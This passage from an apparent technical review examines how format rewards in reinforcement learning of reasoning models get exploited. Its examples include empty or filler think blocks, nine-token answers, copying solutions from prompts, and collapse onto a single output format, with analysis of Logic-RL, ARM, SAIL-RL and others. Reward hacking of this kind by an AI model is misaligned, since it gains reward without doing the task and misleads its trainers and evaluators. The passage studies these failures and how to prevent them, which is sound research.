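The reward plot raises a more basic problem. Its axis is marked from −8 to −4, but an output with an accepted layout scores at least −2 under the composite reward, even if its answer is wrong. The average total reward works out as:

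average reward = −9 + 7 × (share with an accepted layout) + 8 × (share with a right answer)

If the average reward is −4, at most 71% of outputs can have an accepted layout, even if every answer is wrong. If 30% of the answers are right, that share falls to 37%. A model that had fully converged on answer-only outputs would average −2 or higher. Either the run with the weaker penalty hadn't converged, or the plot shows something other than the total reward, such as the reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

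### The change near step 600

Sanyal and colleagues also show a single run in which, around step 600, the model's distance from the starting model rose sharply, its reward jumped and its outputs became much shorter. They say the model discovered the shortcut at this point, and that the extra reward came from format, not correctness.

The composite reward complicates that account. A model that already wrote an accepted think-then-answer layout would gain no reward by dropping the think block. The reward could jump only if more answers were correct or more outputs passed the layout check. If correctness didn't improve, many of the earlier outputs must have been failing the check. In that case, the model would have been learning to produce an accepted layout rather than abandoning reasoning that already earned the same reward.

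The evidence against an improvement in correctness is also indirect. Sanyal and colleagues point to the lower final accuracy of models trained with the composite reward, but a model can improve at step 600 and still end up less accurate than one trained with the strict reward. Separate curves for correctness and format would show whether correctness improved. They might also show whether shorter outputs raised both rewards at once because long ones had been hitting a length limit before they reached the box and the closing tag. The paper's table of training settings doesn't give a limit.

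The growing distance from the starting model doesn't explain the change either, since any large change in the model's outputs tends to increase that distance. The run shows that an abrupt change can happen under this reward, much like the sudden jumps in some earlier work on reward hacking. One run can't show how often this happens or whether step 600 has any significance.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Tina*, where they trained LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The format reward and output length showed sharp turning points, but the accuracy reward did not. They suggest that LoRA works so cheaply because it quickly adapts the format of a model's reasoning and leaves most of its knowledge intact. Sanyal and colleagues also used LoRA in all their runs, so it might have contributed to the sudden change near step 600, along with the composite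 reward.

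## Think-then-answer rewards satisfied with trivial reasoning

A strict reward penalises a model for leaving out the think block, but it accepts any text inside the block, or an empty block. Models have filled the block with a stock phrase, repeated a few sentences or left it empty. The clearest cases come from tasks where the model could reach the answer without written steps, because there were only two possible answers or the prompt already contained the solution.

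### Early exploits on logic puzzles

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Logic-RL*, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek-R1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible, so Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generates these puzzles, so each has exactly one solution and the answer is easy to check.

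The prompt asked for a think block followed by an answer block. Under an early version of the rules, the model did several things that Xie and colleagues hadn't intended:

- It skipped the think block and answered directly.
- It put its reasoning inside the answer block.
- It guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning.
- It added irrelevant text to the answer.
- It gave the right answer in a form the extractor couldn't read.
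- It went back to thinking after it had already answered.
- It filled the think block with a copy of the question or a phrase such as "thinking process here".

The first two behaviours on the list are leaving out the reasoning and putting it in the wrong place, and a strict format pattern catches both. Filler is harder to catch because the output still matches the pattern. Xie and colleagues call all seven behaviours reward hacking, but an unreadable answer earns no reward, so that behaviour was probably a mistake. The list doesn't include how often each behaviour occurred.

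They revised the rules as they noticed new problems. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the conclusion had to be readable, and the think block had to contain genuine reasoning. They also recommended ending the prompt with the opening think tag, so that the model starts its output inside the block. Genuine reasoning is much harder to define than tag counts and order, which a pattern match can easily check. A program can reject a known stock phrase or a copy of the question, but new filler will get through until someone writes a rule for it.

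In the final version, the format reward was +1 for a correct layout and −1 for any other. The answer reward was +2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for one with a mistake, and −2 for one that was missing or unreadable. The program compared the answer with the solution only if the layout was valid. In the right layout, a correct answer therefore scored 3 and a readable wrong answer scored −0.5.

Guessing scores poorly under these rules. A puzzle with *n* characters has 2ⁿ possible answers, and the training puzzles had three to seven characters. A correctly formatted random guess scores about −0.06 on average with three characters and −0.47 with seven, while a model that solves 90% of the puzzles averages 2.65.

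Xie and colleagues call the revised reward "nearly unhackable". Training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles raised average accuracy from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, more than any in the training data, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%, while a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. The average output grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps. Scores rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, another mathematics competition, relative to the starting model.

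The model probably couldn't have done this without real reasoning. But written reasoning helps so much on these puzzles that they are a weak test of the rules. A better test would be a task that a model can do well without writing anything down.

### Nine tokens on a two-way choice

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models on a task of that kind in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas for achieving it, and the model must predict which idea scored higher on a particular benchmark. The full dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. They trained Qwen3 8B with DAPO and sampled four outputs per question.

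A right prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The format reward added half a point for think tags and half a point for the label "Answer:", and deducted half a point for each if missing. The reward did not depend on what the model wrote between the tags.

As the run approached step 24,000, the average output suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Output length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its level before step 23,000. Nine tokens can hold the tags, the label and a prediction, but not an argument. The model had stopped reasoning but kept the tags, which still earned a full point more than leaving them out.

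The output limit probably contributed to this. Outputs were limited to 3,600 tokens, and one that reached the limit before giving an answer could score at most −3. A short answer with the right tags and label scored −2 if wrong and 4 if right. Once many long outputs were hitting the limit, training would have favoured short ones whether or not they were more accurate, because even a wrong short answer would have scored higher.

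That could explain the sudden shift, but the model also had to keep earning reward after it stopped reasoning, and a two-way choice makes this easy. With the right tags and label, the average reward is:

average reward = 6 × (share of right predictions) − 2

A random guess is right half the time, so it averages 1 point. Four random guesses have an 87.5% chance of including both right and wrong answers, so the update nearly always has a right answer to reinforce, even if none of the outputs contains reasoning. On a seven-character logic puzzle, four random guesses include the right answer only about 3% of the time.

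A model can also do much better than chance on this task without written reasoning. Mule and colleagues counted a pair of ideas as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the correct labels alone, and it scored 77.1%. All of their Qwen3 models trained to reason scored lower, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5, with 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

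The model apparently lost almost none of its correctness reward when it stopped writing out its steps on the forecasting task, whereas a model of this size would lose most of it by doing the same on GSM8K.

### A length penalty and a supervised start

Mule and colleagues first tried to fix the collapse by penalizing outputs shorter than 600 characters. They also raised beta from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction, so the outputs were longer but no more useful.

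Supervised fine-tuning on examples that contained reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, worked better. One version of the model was fine-tuned on 170 examples with explanations taken from published papers, and the other on 2,738 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. After fine-tuning alone, both were poor forecasters, scoring only 37.5% and 25.5%. Reinforcement learning with DAPO then raised the scores to 71.4% and 68.9%, and both models kept writing coherent explanations.

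A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model produces. If nearly every output starts with an organised argument, there are few bare answers to compare with it during training. The examples may also have taught the model to finish its argument well before the output limit, which would have removed the pressure towards very short answers.

The supervised start worked less well with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. When Mule and colleagues used it, the explanations got shorter during training and often became superficial. For example, the model would write that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

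These poor explanations didn't make the predictions worse. On the main test, the Dr. GRPO model and the DAPO model trained from the same starting point both scored 71.35%. The Dr. GRPO model scored 49.1% to the DAPO model's 48.4% on a test set from other research fields, and 67.5% to 61.8% on one built by a different team. The correctness reward therefore gave the model little or no incentive to write better explanations. The DAPO model's explanations may not have influenced its predictions either.

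### A solution in the prompt

A model can also skip its reasoning when it can already see the answer. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, developed a method that shows a model part of a reference solution when it can't solve a problem by itself. For comparison, they also trained a model that always saw the complete solution. Its training reward rose quickly, but its early outputs were extremely short, because it could copy the answer in a few tokens. It did poorly on validation problems presented without the solution.

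The format reward had little to do with this. In Phan and colleagues' examples, a wrong answer in the right format scores only 0.1 out of 1, so nearly all the reward came from correctness. With the solution in the prompt, written steps no longer made a right answer more likely, so the correctness reward stopped favouring them.

A simulation in the same paper shows how little a model may learn this way. Each artificial problem required several decisions before the final answer, and a random guess had a 1% chance of being right. A policy trained with the full solution in view scored 1% when the solution was removed, so it had learned nothing useful about the problems. GRPO without hints scored 0% on the hard problems after three passes through the data, and the new method scored 99.5%.

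The new method starts without hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model sees a little more of the solution as a hint on the next pass through the data, and if an attempt succeeds, it sees a little less. The main reinforcement learning update uses only the attempts without hints. The model also trains on an answer written with a hint, but only if that answer scores higher than all the unaided attempts. It then learns to produce the answer from the original question alone.

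This prevents the model from relying on a solution that won't be available later, but it doesn't guarantee that accepted answers contain reasoning, because acceptance depends only on the score. An output that copies the answer and adds a line of filler could still qualify, especially once the hint includes the final answer. Phan and colleagues report that outputs stayed longer with their method than with full hints, which suggests such copying wasn't common.

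### Minimum lengths and product rewards

Another approach is to make the reward depend on what is inside the think block, most simply by setting a minimum length. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained models to solve mathematics problems in several languages, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the format. The format point required at least 100 characters in the think block.

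In the same study, models trained without any format reward often skipped reasoning steps, repeated themselves or added irrelevant text, particularly in languages such as Thai and Swahili. The problem was worst in small models. This comparison supports having a format reward, but it doesn't show how much the 100-character minimum contributed, because removing the reward also removed the layout requirement.

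Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, scored the quality of the reasoning instead. They trained models that take images as well as text, using three scores:

- **Judgement** is 1 if the model correctly decides whether the question needs reasoning, and 0 otherwise.
- **Thinking** is the average of three yes-or-no verdicts from another AI model. These cover whether the reasoning is logical, whether its claims are factually grounded, and whether the answer follows from it.
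- **Answer** is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The total reward multiplies the three scores and adds a small amount for format:

reward = 0.9 × (judgement × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

Because the three scores are multiplied, the model loses 90% of the possible reward if any of them is zero. If they were averaged, a correct answer with worthless reasoning could still earn two thirds of the available points. Switching from an average to a product raised accuracy on MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, from 46.1% to 49.4%, and added 3.1 and 2.3 points on two other benchmarks.

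The table uses the earlier pen question (7 packs of 12 pens, minus 15) to show which outputs each approach accepts. Every output has the correct answer, 69, in the right place. The last column is based on a literal reading of the three verdicts' written definitions, and a real AI judge might decide differently.

| Think block | Characters | 100-character minimum | Thinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
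| (empty) | 0 | Fails | 1/3 |
| thinking process here | 21 | Fails | 1/3 |
| 7 packs of 12 make 84 pens. 84 − 15 = 69. | 41 | Fails | 1 |
| A teacher buys 7 packs of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. We need to find how many pens she has left. | 101 | Passes | 1/3 |

With the minimum length, the only think block that solves the problem fails the format check, while one that just restates the question passes. On easy questions, a model would have to pad good reasoning to earn the format point. The limit is also stricter in some languages than in others, since 100 characters of Chinese can hold far more content than 100 characters of English. A higher limit would require even more padding, and a model can meet it by repeating itself, as the 600-character penalty in the forecasting experiment showed.

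SAIL-RL's thinking score separates real working from filler much better, but filler can still earn some reward. The factual check fails only if the judge finds a contradiction, and an empty think block contradicts nothing, so it would pass one of the three checks and earn a total reward of 0.4. Shu and colleagues say that empty reasoning would score zero. That may well be true in practice, but only if the judge is stricter than the definitions.

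An output with a correct answer earns 0.7 if its reasoning is logical and factual but doesn't support the answer. A wrong answer in the right format earns only 0.1. If all the other outputs for a hard question are wrong, a correct output with filler or irrelevant reasoning gets the highest reward in its group, and training makes it more likely.

Even a perfect thinking score doesn't prove that the reasoning was needed. A model could choose an answer first and then write a convincing explanation that passes all three checks. It might also learn to exploit the judge. Shu and colleagues tried three judges, and MathVision accuracy stayed between 48.4% and 49.7%. The choice of judge therefore made little difference, although all three could share the same weaknesses.

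By design, SAIL-RL also lets a model skip reasoning on simple questions. The trained model used reasoning on 99.8% of MathVision questions but on only 7.5% of OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Skipping seems sensible there, since the model scored 91.3% on OCRBench, compared with 88.7% for a version that always reasoned.

### Rewards for format alone

All of these designs reward correct answers. Some researchers have instead rewarded only format, and the effect on accuracy has varied widely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a format-only reward raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 13.8 points.

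An informal experiment with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a general-purpose model about one fourteenth the size, had the opposite result. The model was prompted to solve GSM8K problems step by step and put the final answer in answer tags, but the reward depended only on the tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

Part of the difference may come from how the answers were graded. If a grader reads the answer from a box or a tag, a model can improve its score just by putting answers it already gets right in that format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* compared strict and lenient scoring and showed that this can account for most of a gain on MATH-500. In the small experiment, the grader took the last number in the output, with or without tags, so better formatting was much less likely to raise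 the score.

Grading doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed, though. A format-only reward ignores whether answers are correct, so its effect on accuracy depends on what the model already tends to write with the format. A model trained heavily on mathematics may usually write a full solution when it writes a boxed answer, so rewarding the box would also reinforce the solution. A small general-purpose model might often write the tags with little or no working, and training would reinforce that instead.

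The timing fits this explanation. By step 20, the small model used the right format 96.8% of the time, and its accuracy had dropped to 6.0%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore happened while the model was learning the format. After that, nearly all the outputs in each group earned the same reward, so training had little left to reinforce.

A second run with the same small model weighted the reward 70% for correctness and 30% for format. Correct formatting rose from 39.0% to 83.8%, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%. The model could evidently learn the tags without getting worse at mathematics, as long as correct answers also earned reward. However, each version was run only once, on a small set of problems.

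The accuracy figures don't show whether the format-only model stopped writing out its reasoning or just made more mistakes in it. A model this small could plausibly score 2.5% without any written reasoning, since even much larger models do badly on GSM8K when they answer directly. Careless reasoning could lead to the same score, as could extra numbers after the answer, which would make the grader read the wrong one.

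## Four permitted formats and convergence on the longest

Training with a free choice of format can also make a model write more. In *ARM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught language models four ways of answering, from a bare answer to long reasoning, and then trained them with plain GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Within about ten training steps, the models had converged on long reasoning, the format they had used least. Wu and colleagues call this format collapse, a term that also fits convergence on any other permitted format. They call models trained with a modified algorithm that keeps the shorter formats in use ARM (Adaptive Reasoning Model).

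### Teaching the formats

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 10,800 questions from AQuA-Rat, a set of algebra word problems, with each question solved in all four formats. The dataset already had direct answers and short solutions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning. Wu and colleagues discarded solutions that reached a wrong answer. The table shows what each format would look like for the pen question.

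| Format | Text before the answer of 69 | Average tokens in the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | 11 |
| Short reasoning | 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69 | 100 |
| Code | A small program and its predicted output | 245 |
| Long reasoning | The same steps, with rereading, doubts and checks | 1,151 |

Each kind of reasoning has its own pair of tags, and the final answer goes in answer tags. A direct answer has only the answer tags, so the first tag a model writes determines the format. In the code format, the model writes a program and predicts what it would return, without an interpreter running the program. In preliminary tests without the supervised stage, models mixed up the formats, for instance by putting a short solution inside the long-reasoning tags.

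Fine-tuning taught the formats but not when to use them. The 7B model answered directly about 36% of the time and used long reasoning about 12% of the time on both easy questions (commonsense) and medium ones (mathematics and symbolic puzzles). Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.6% to 54.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the direct answers, which were right only 35.2% of the time on medium tasks.

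### Ten steps of plain GRPO

The reinforcement learning stage used 19,800 new questions: 4,900 from CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge), 7,400 from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH. Each step covered 1,024 questions with eight outputs per question, and beta was 0.001. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for format.

After this training, the 7B model used long reasoning for every evaluation question, easy or hard. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 73.2%, and its average output grew from 347 to 1,173 tokens.

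Differences in accuracy between the formats largely explain this. Wu and colleagues measured each format's accuracy on the 7B ARM model by supplying the first tag, which forced the model to use that format. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Forced format | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 84.1% (10) | 22.9% (11) | 23.1% (13) | 0% (12) |
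| Short reasoning | 81.3% (33) | 85.0% (124) | 70.9% (633) | 10.0% (2,010) |
| Code | 84.4% (140) | 84.2% (285) | 65.9% (559) | 10.0% (1,821) |
| Long reasoning | 84.0% (259) | 91.8% (426) | 77.2% (1,220) | 20.0% (4,130) |

These figures were measured after the modified training, so the gaps at the start of plain GRPO may have been different. But on mathematics, long reasoning is the most accurate format and direct answers are far less accurate, which is enough for an accuracy reward to favour long reasoning.

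The GSM8K figure for direct answers is further evidence that training doesn't easily teach a model to do arithmetic internally. The 7B ARM model had practised direct answers in the supervised stage and trained on GSM8K in the second stage, but it still got only 22.9% right without written working, about the same as Qwen 2.5 7B without either stage. The test isn't perfect, because ARM had stopped using direct answers for mathematics by the end of training and so had little chance to improve them.

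On CommonsenseQA, the plain GRPO model reasoned at length even though a direct answer of 10 tokens did as well as 259 tokens of reasoning. The most likely reason is that its choice of format spread from one kind of task to another. Three quarters of the training questions were mathematics, so the model may have learned to open with the long-reasoning tag.

Two results support this. Wu and colleagues trained a version of ARM on AIME problems alone, and it used long reasoning on 79.4% of questions in CommonsenseQA and 83.0% in OpenBookQA, both easy tests. In *ARM2*, a follow-up with the same project lead, Xie, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text and images with five formats. Plain GRPO again led mostly to long reasoning. On MME-RealWorld, a set of questions about images, the GRPO model scored 43.4% with an average of 557 tokens, while the version with only supervised training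 scored 48.2% with 114. The two models differ in more than their format, but it looks as though a format can do best across the training mixture as a whole and still be a poor choice for some of the tasks in it.

Long reasoning can also lead a model to get an easy question wrong. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a maid empties a trash can, and the correct answer is the motel. The plain GRPO model discussed all five options at length and nearly chose the motel, but settled on the alley. ARM answered correctly in two short sentences.

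### How Ada-GRPO protects rare formats

Wu and colleagues' modified algorithm, Ada-GRPO, changes the rewards before GRPO turns them into advantages:

1. For each output, count how many of the *G* outputs in the group use the same format. Call this number *F*.
2. Multiply the output's reward by *G*/*F*, so a right answer in a rare format earns more.
3. Shrink this factor towards 1 as training goes on.
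4. Compute the advantages from the new rewards in the usual way.

With *t* for the current step and *T* for the last one, the factor simplifies to:

factor = 1 + ½ × (*G*/*F* − 1) × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

The factor starts at *G*/*F*, is halfway to 1 in the middle of training, and reaches 1 at the end. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever the factor, so a response in a rare format is rewarded only if its answer is correct.

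In an example group of eight outputs, six are long and two are direct answers. The initial factors are 8/6, or 1.33, for the long outputs and 8/2, or 4, for the direct answers. Five of the long outputs and one of the direct answers are correct.

| Output | Number | Advantage with plain GRPO | With Ada-GRPO at the start | With Ada-GRPO halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | 5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.17 |
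| Long, wrong | 1 | −1.73 | −1.15 | −1.41 |
| Direct, right | 1 | 0.58 | 2.31 | 1.97 |
| Direct, wrong | 1 | −1.73 | −1.15 | −1.41 |

With plain GRPO, the average advantage is 0.19 for the long outputs and −0.58 for the direct answers, so direct answers become rarer. At the start of Ada-GRPO, these averages are −0.19 and 0.58, so the same eight outputs push the model towards direct answers, even though long reasoning was right more often. Halfway through, the averages are −0.09 and 0.28. By the end, they match the plain GRPO values.

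The initial factor pushes each format towards a share of the outputs proportional to its accuracy, not towards equal use. Multiplying by *G*/*F* gives each format a total reward of *G* times its accuracy, however many outputs used it. A format therefore becomes more common only while its share of the group is smaller than its accuracy divided by the sum of all the formats' accuracies. In the example, direct answers are 50% accurate and the other format is 83% accurate. If those accuracies stayed the same, direct answers would become more common until they made up 37.5% of the outputs.

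Wu and colleagues included the decay because a permanent bonus for rarity could keep a less accurate format in use. Without the decay, test accuracy fluctuated more during training. Ada-GRPO still gives the tag that selects the format the same advantage as every other token in the output. A later method for models with two formats, *ADaPT* (2026), uses token-level rewards to separate the choice of format from the correctness of the answer.

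### Format use, accuracy and length after Ada-GRPO

Ada-GRPO kept several formats in use, as these percentages for the 7B model show.

| Tasks | Training | Direct | Short | Code | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Supervised only | 36.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 12.1 |
| Easy | With Ada-GRPO | 18.8 | 21.5 | 21.9 | 37.8 |
| Medium | Supervised only | 35.9 | 24.8 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Medium | With Ada-GRPO | 1.4 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
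| Hard (AIME 2025) | Supervised only | 40.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 |
| Hard (AIME 2025) | With Ada-GRPO | 0 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.7 |

ARM adapted most clearly in its use of direct answers, which it almost never gave outside the easy tasks and never gave for mathematics. Its use of long reasoning adapted less well. ARM used long reasoning nearly as often on easy questions as on medium ones, although a direct answer would usually have done just as well on CommonsenseQA. It used long reasoning more often on AIME, but that result comes from only 30 problems.

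The next table compares the three versions of the 7B model, again with average tokens in brackets.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 80.8% (136) | 54.4% (184) | 30.4% (348) | 0% (1,239) | 53.0% (347) |
| With plain GRPO | 83.1% (491) | 92.8% (739) | 79.4% (1,410) | 16.7% (3,196) | 73.2% (1,173) |
| With Ada-GRPO | 86.1% (136) | 89.2% (305) | 73.9% (889) | 16.7% (3,253) | 72.0% (766) |

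Ada-GRPO cut the average output length by 35%, and training took about half as long because the model had less text to generate. Wu and colleagues say that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average at all three model sizes, based on a majority vote over eight outputs per question. For single outputs, the average loss was 2.1 points for the 3B model, 1.2 for the 7B and 1.5 for the 14B, and the 7B model lost 5.5 points on MATH.

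When Wu and colleagues forced the 7B ARM model to use long reasoning on everything, it averaged 74.5%, which is 2.5 points higher than when it selected the format itself and slightly higher than the plain GRPO model. So training on a mixture of formats didn't damage its long reasoning. The accuracy reward would also still have favoured long reasoning at the end of training, just as the factor protecting the other formats reached 1. Wu and colleagues don't report what happens if training continues from there, but the model could well drift back to long reasoning.

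The paper also tests Llama 3.2 3B. Ada-GRPO reduced its average output from 347 to 158 tokens on CommonsenseQA, but only from 677 to 546 on GSM8K, where the model sometimes repeated itself. Accuracy fell by 0.2 and 1.4 points, respectively. The paper gives format percentages only for the 7B Qwen model, so for the other models the main evidence of collapse is output length.

### Training that shortened the reasoning

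A change to the reward can make the model collapse toward short outputs instead of long ones. *ARM2* keeps the bonus for rare formats and adds a length penalty, which multiplies the reward of the longest output in a group by about 0.61 and leaves the shortest one's unchanged. When Xie and colleagues removed the bonus but kept the penalty, the model wrote extremely short outputs and lost accuracy on almost every task.

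The task matters too. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that on subjective tasks, answering without reasoning improved faster than answering with it, and average output length dropped sharply after about 70 steps. This fits the accuracy explanation, since the format without reasoning had the advantage here. The model also matters, since enforcing reasoning consistently helped Mistral 7B but had mixed results for Qwen2.5.

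In *ARM*, training converged on the format that was rarest at the start, but a model's starting habits can still matter. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that already preferred brief answers on multiple-choice questions about audio. The reward was based on the answer and the tags. Reasoning shrank from an average of 62.6 words to 1.75 by step 996, while the reward climbed to 0.83. Unlike Wu and colleagues' model, this one had not first been taught to reason at length.

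### Differences from the composite-reward experiment

Sanyal and colleagues' convergence on answer-only outputs isn't directly comparable to ARM's seemingly opposite result, because the formats in the two experiments aren't equivalent. An answer-only output can still contain all the working, whereas ARM's direct answers averaged between 10 and 21 tokens on every benchmark. When ARM's model chose that format, it gave up the written steps and lost most of its reward on mathematics.

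ARM's other labels were looser. Its forced "short" reasoning averaged 2,010 tokens on AIME, against 100 in the examples it had learned from.

The supervised stage is another large difference. Long reasoning started at about 12% of outputs, so roughly 65% of groups of eight would contain at least one long output for GRPO to compare with the others. Sanyal and colleagues used no such stage, and their models' starting shares are unknown.

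They also gave a separate format reward, whereas Wu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, so a direct answer received nothing unless it was right. Training scale and KL penalty strength also differed. Length bias in the update is a less likely explanation, because Ada-GRPO's objective weights every token in a group equally and Sanyal and colleagues' variant of GRPO also corrects for length.

Neither team tested these differences one at a time. Wu and colleagues didn't add a flat format reward to their training, change the starting share of long reasoning, or run plain GRPO only on easy questions, where direct answers were about as accurate as long reasoning. Their AIME-only run comes closest, but it shifted the training questions toward ones that favour long reasoning. The missing runs are feasible because the project's code page (TEAM-ARM, 2025) provides the data, models and scripts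 for both stages.

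## Output formats from pretraining and the one that survives reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning set the starting shares of ARM's four formats, but the underlying Qwen models had already trained on mathematical data that Alibaba hasn't disclosed. That data could have favoured one format. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on public datasets, so they knew which solution styles each model had seen. Reinforcement learning usually drove a model towards one of those styles, though not always the most accurate or the most common one. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reported a later experiment in which a model kept two ways of reasoning and learned which problems each one suited.

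### Three styles of worked solution

Zhao and colleagues' models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretraining mixtures included two collections of mathematical documents and some of the question-answer datasets in this table.

| Dataset | Examples | Source of the solutions | How its style would solve the pen question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function that repeats the question in a note, computes 7 × 12 − 15 in named steps and returns the result |
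| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral 8x7B | A short program between code tags, then the answer in a box |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Sentences and equations without code, then the answer in a box |

The researchers changed a mixture by repeating a dataset, so "4× OpenMathInstruct1" means the model saw that dataset four times. A program identified TinyGSM outputs by their function name and OpenMathInstruct1 outputs by their code tags. It counted everything else as natural language, which could include garbled outputs.

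When a response contained code, the grading program ran it to get the answer. In either code style, a model had to set up the calculation but could leave the arithmetic to Python, whereas in natural language it had to do both. This probably made a very small model more likely to use the code styles. ARM's code format did not provide this help with arithmetic.

The main reinforcement learning runs used PPO and the GSM8K training questions. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with no reward for format.

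### Which style took over

One 150M model was pretrained on all three datasets. It switched to writing only in the TinyGSM style within its first pass through the training questions, and its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. The table compares this run with five others.

| Model | Question-answer data | At the start | Style that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | All three | TinyGSM most accurate | TinyGSM |
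| 150M | TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM, 8× OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B | All three | Natural language least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Natural language |
| 1B | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM more accurate | Natural language |
| 1B | TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | Shares appear only in a plot | OpenMathInstruct1 |

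(For the last run, the appendix text says that natural language won, but the plot's caption says OpenMathInstruct1. The caption is more plausible, because that mixture had no natural-language question-answer dataset.)

In most of the 150M runs, the most accurate style became dominant, even when it started in the minority. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that training shifted models towards the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates.

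The run with 8× OpenMathInstruct1 is the clear exception. The more common style became dominant instead of the more accurate one. Overall accuracy dropped as this happened and fell further near the end of the run. GRPO led to the same dominant style and the same kind of collapse. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning but don't establish its cause.

Memorisation is one possible cause. OpenMathInstruct1 was built from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and reinforcement learning used the GSM8K training questions. After eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the model may have been much better at reproducing its solutions to familiar questions than at solving new ones in the same style. Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy on test questions, so a style could have earned the most reward in training but had lower accuracy in their plots. TinyGSM also drew on GSM8K's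 training set, but this model saw TinyGSM only once.

The accuracy figures may also be misleading because each style's score covers only the outputs that the model chose to write in that style. Suppose natural language is right on 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and TinyGSM code on 80% and 30%. If 80% of the code outputs answer easy questions and 80% of the natural-language outputs answer hard ones, code will score 70% overall and natural language only 50%, even though code is worse on both kinds of question. PPO and GRPO both compare an output's reward with the reward expected for the same question, so they would favour natural language here. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in *ARM* by forcing the model to answer every question in each format.

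This effect could also have contributed to the 1B results, where natural language won despite a lower starting accuracy. Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the 1B model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language. If its natural-language solutions improved faster during training, starting accuracy would not have reliably predicted which format won. The 1B model did end up more accurate than the 150M model pretrained on the same data.

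### The penalty, the algorithm and lost variety

The default KL coefficient was 0.001. With PPO and a coefficient of 0.01, the 150M model trained on all three datasets still produced mostly TinyGSM-style outputs but kept some natural-language ones, and its final accuracy was about the same. Removing the KL penalty gave results similar to the default. In Sanyal and colleagues' comparison under the composite reward, the model with the weaker penalty also moved further from its starting point.

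The coefficient's effect depends on the algorithm. With GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because their PPO code subtracted the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code included it directly in the training objective. GRPO was also less stable. In one run, the model seemed about to settle on natural language but abruptly switched to TinyGSM, and accuracy dropped sharply before recovering.

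Expert Iteration, a third algorithm, changed the mix much less. It samples 64 solutions per question, keeps the distinct correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. After three rounds, the 150M model favored the TinyGSM format only slightly, and its accuracy was lower than with PPO. Every round restarted from the original pretrained model, which probably limited the shift.

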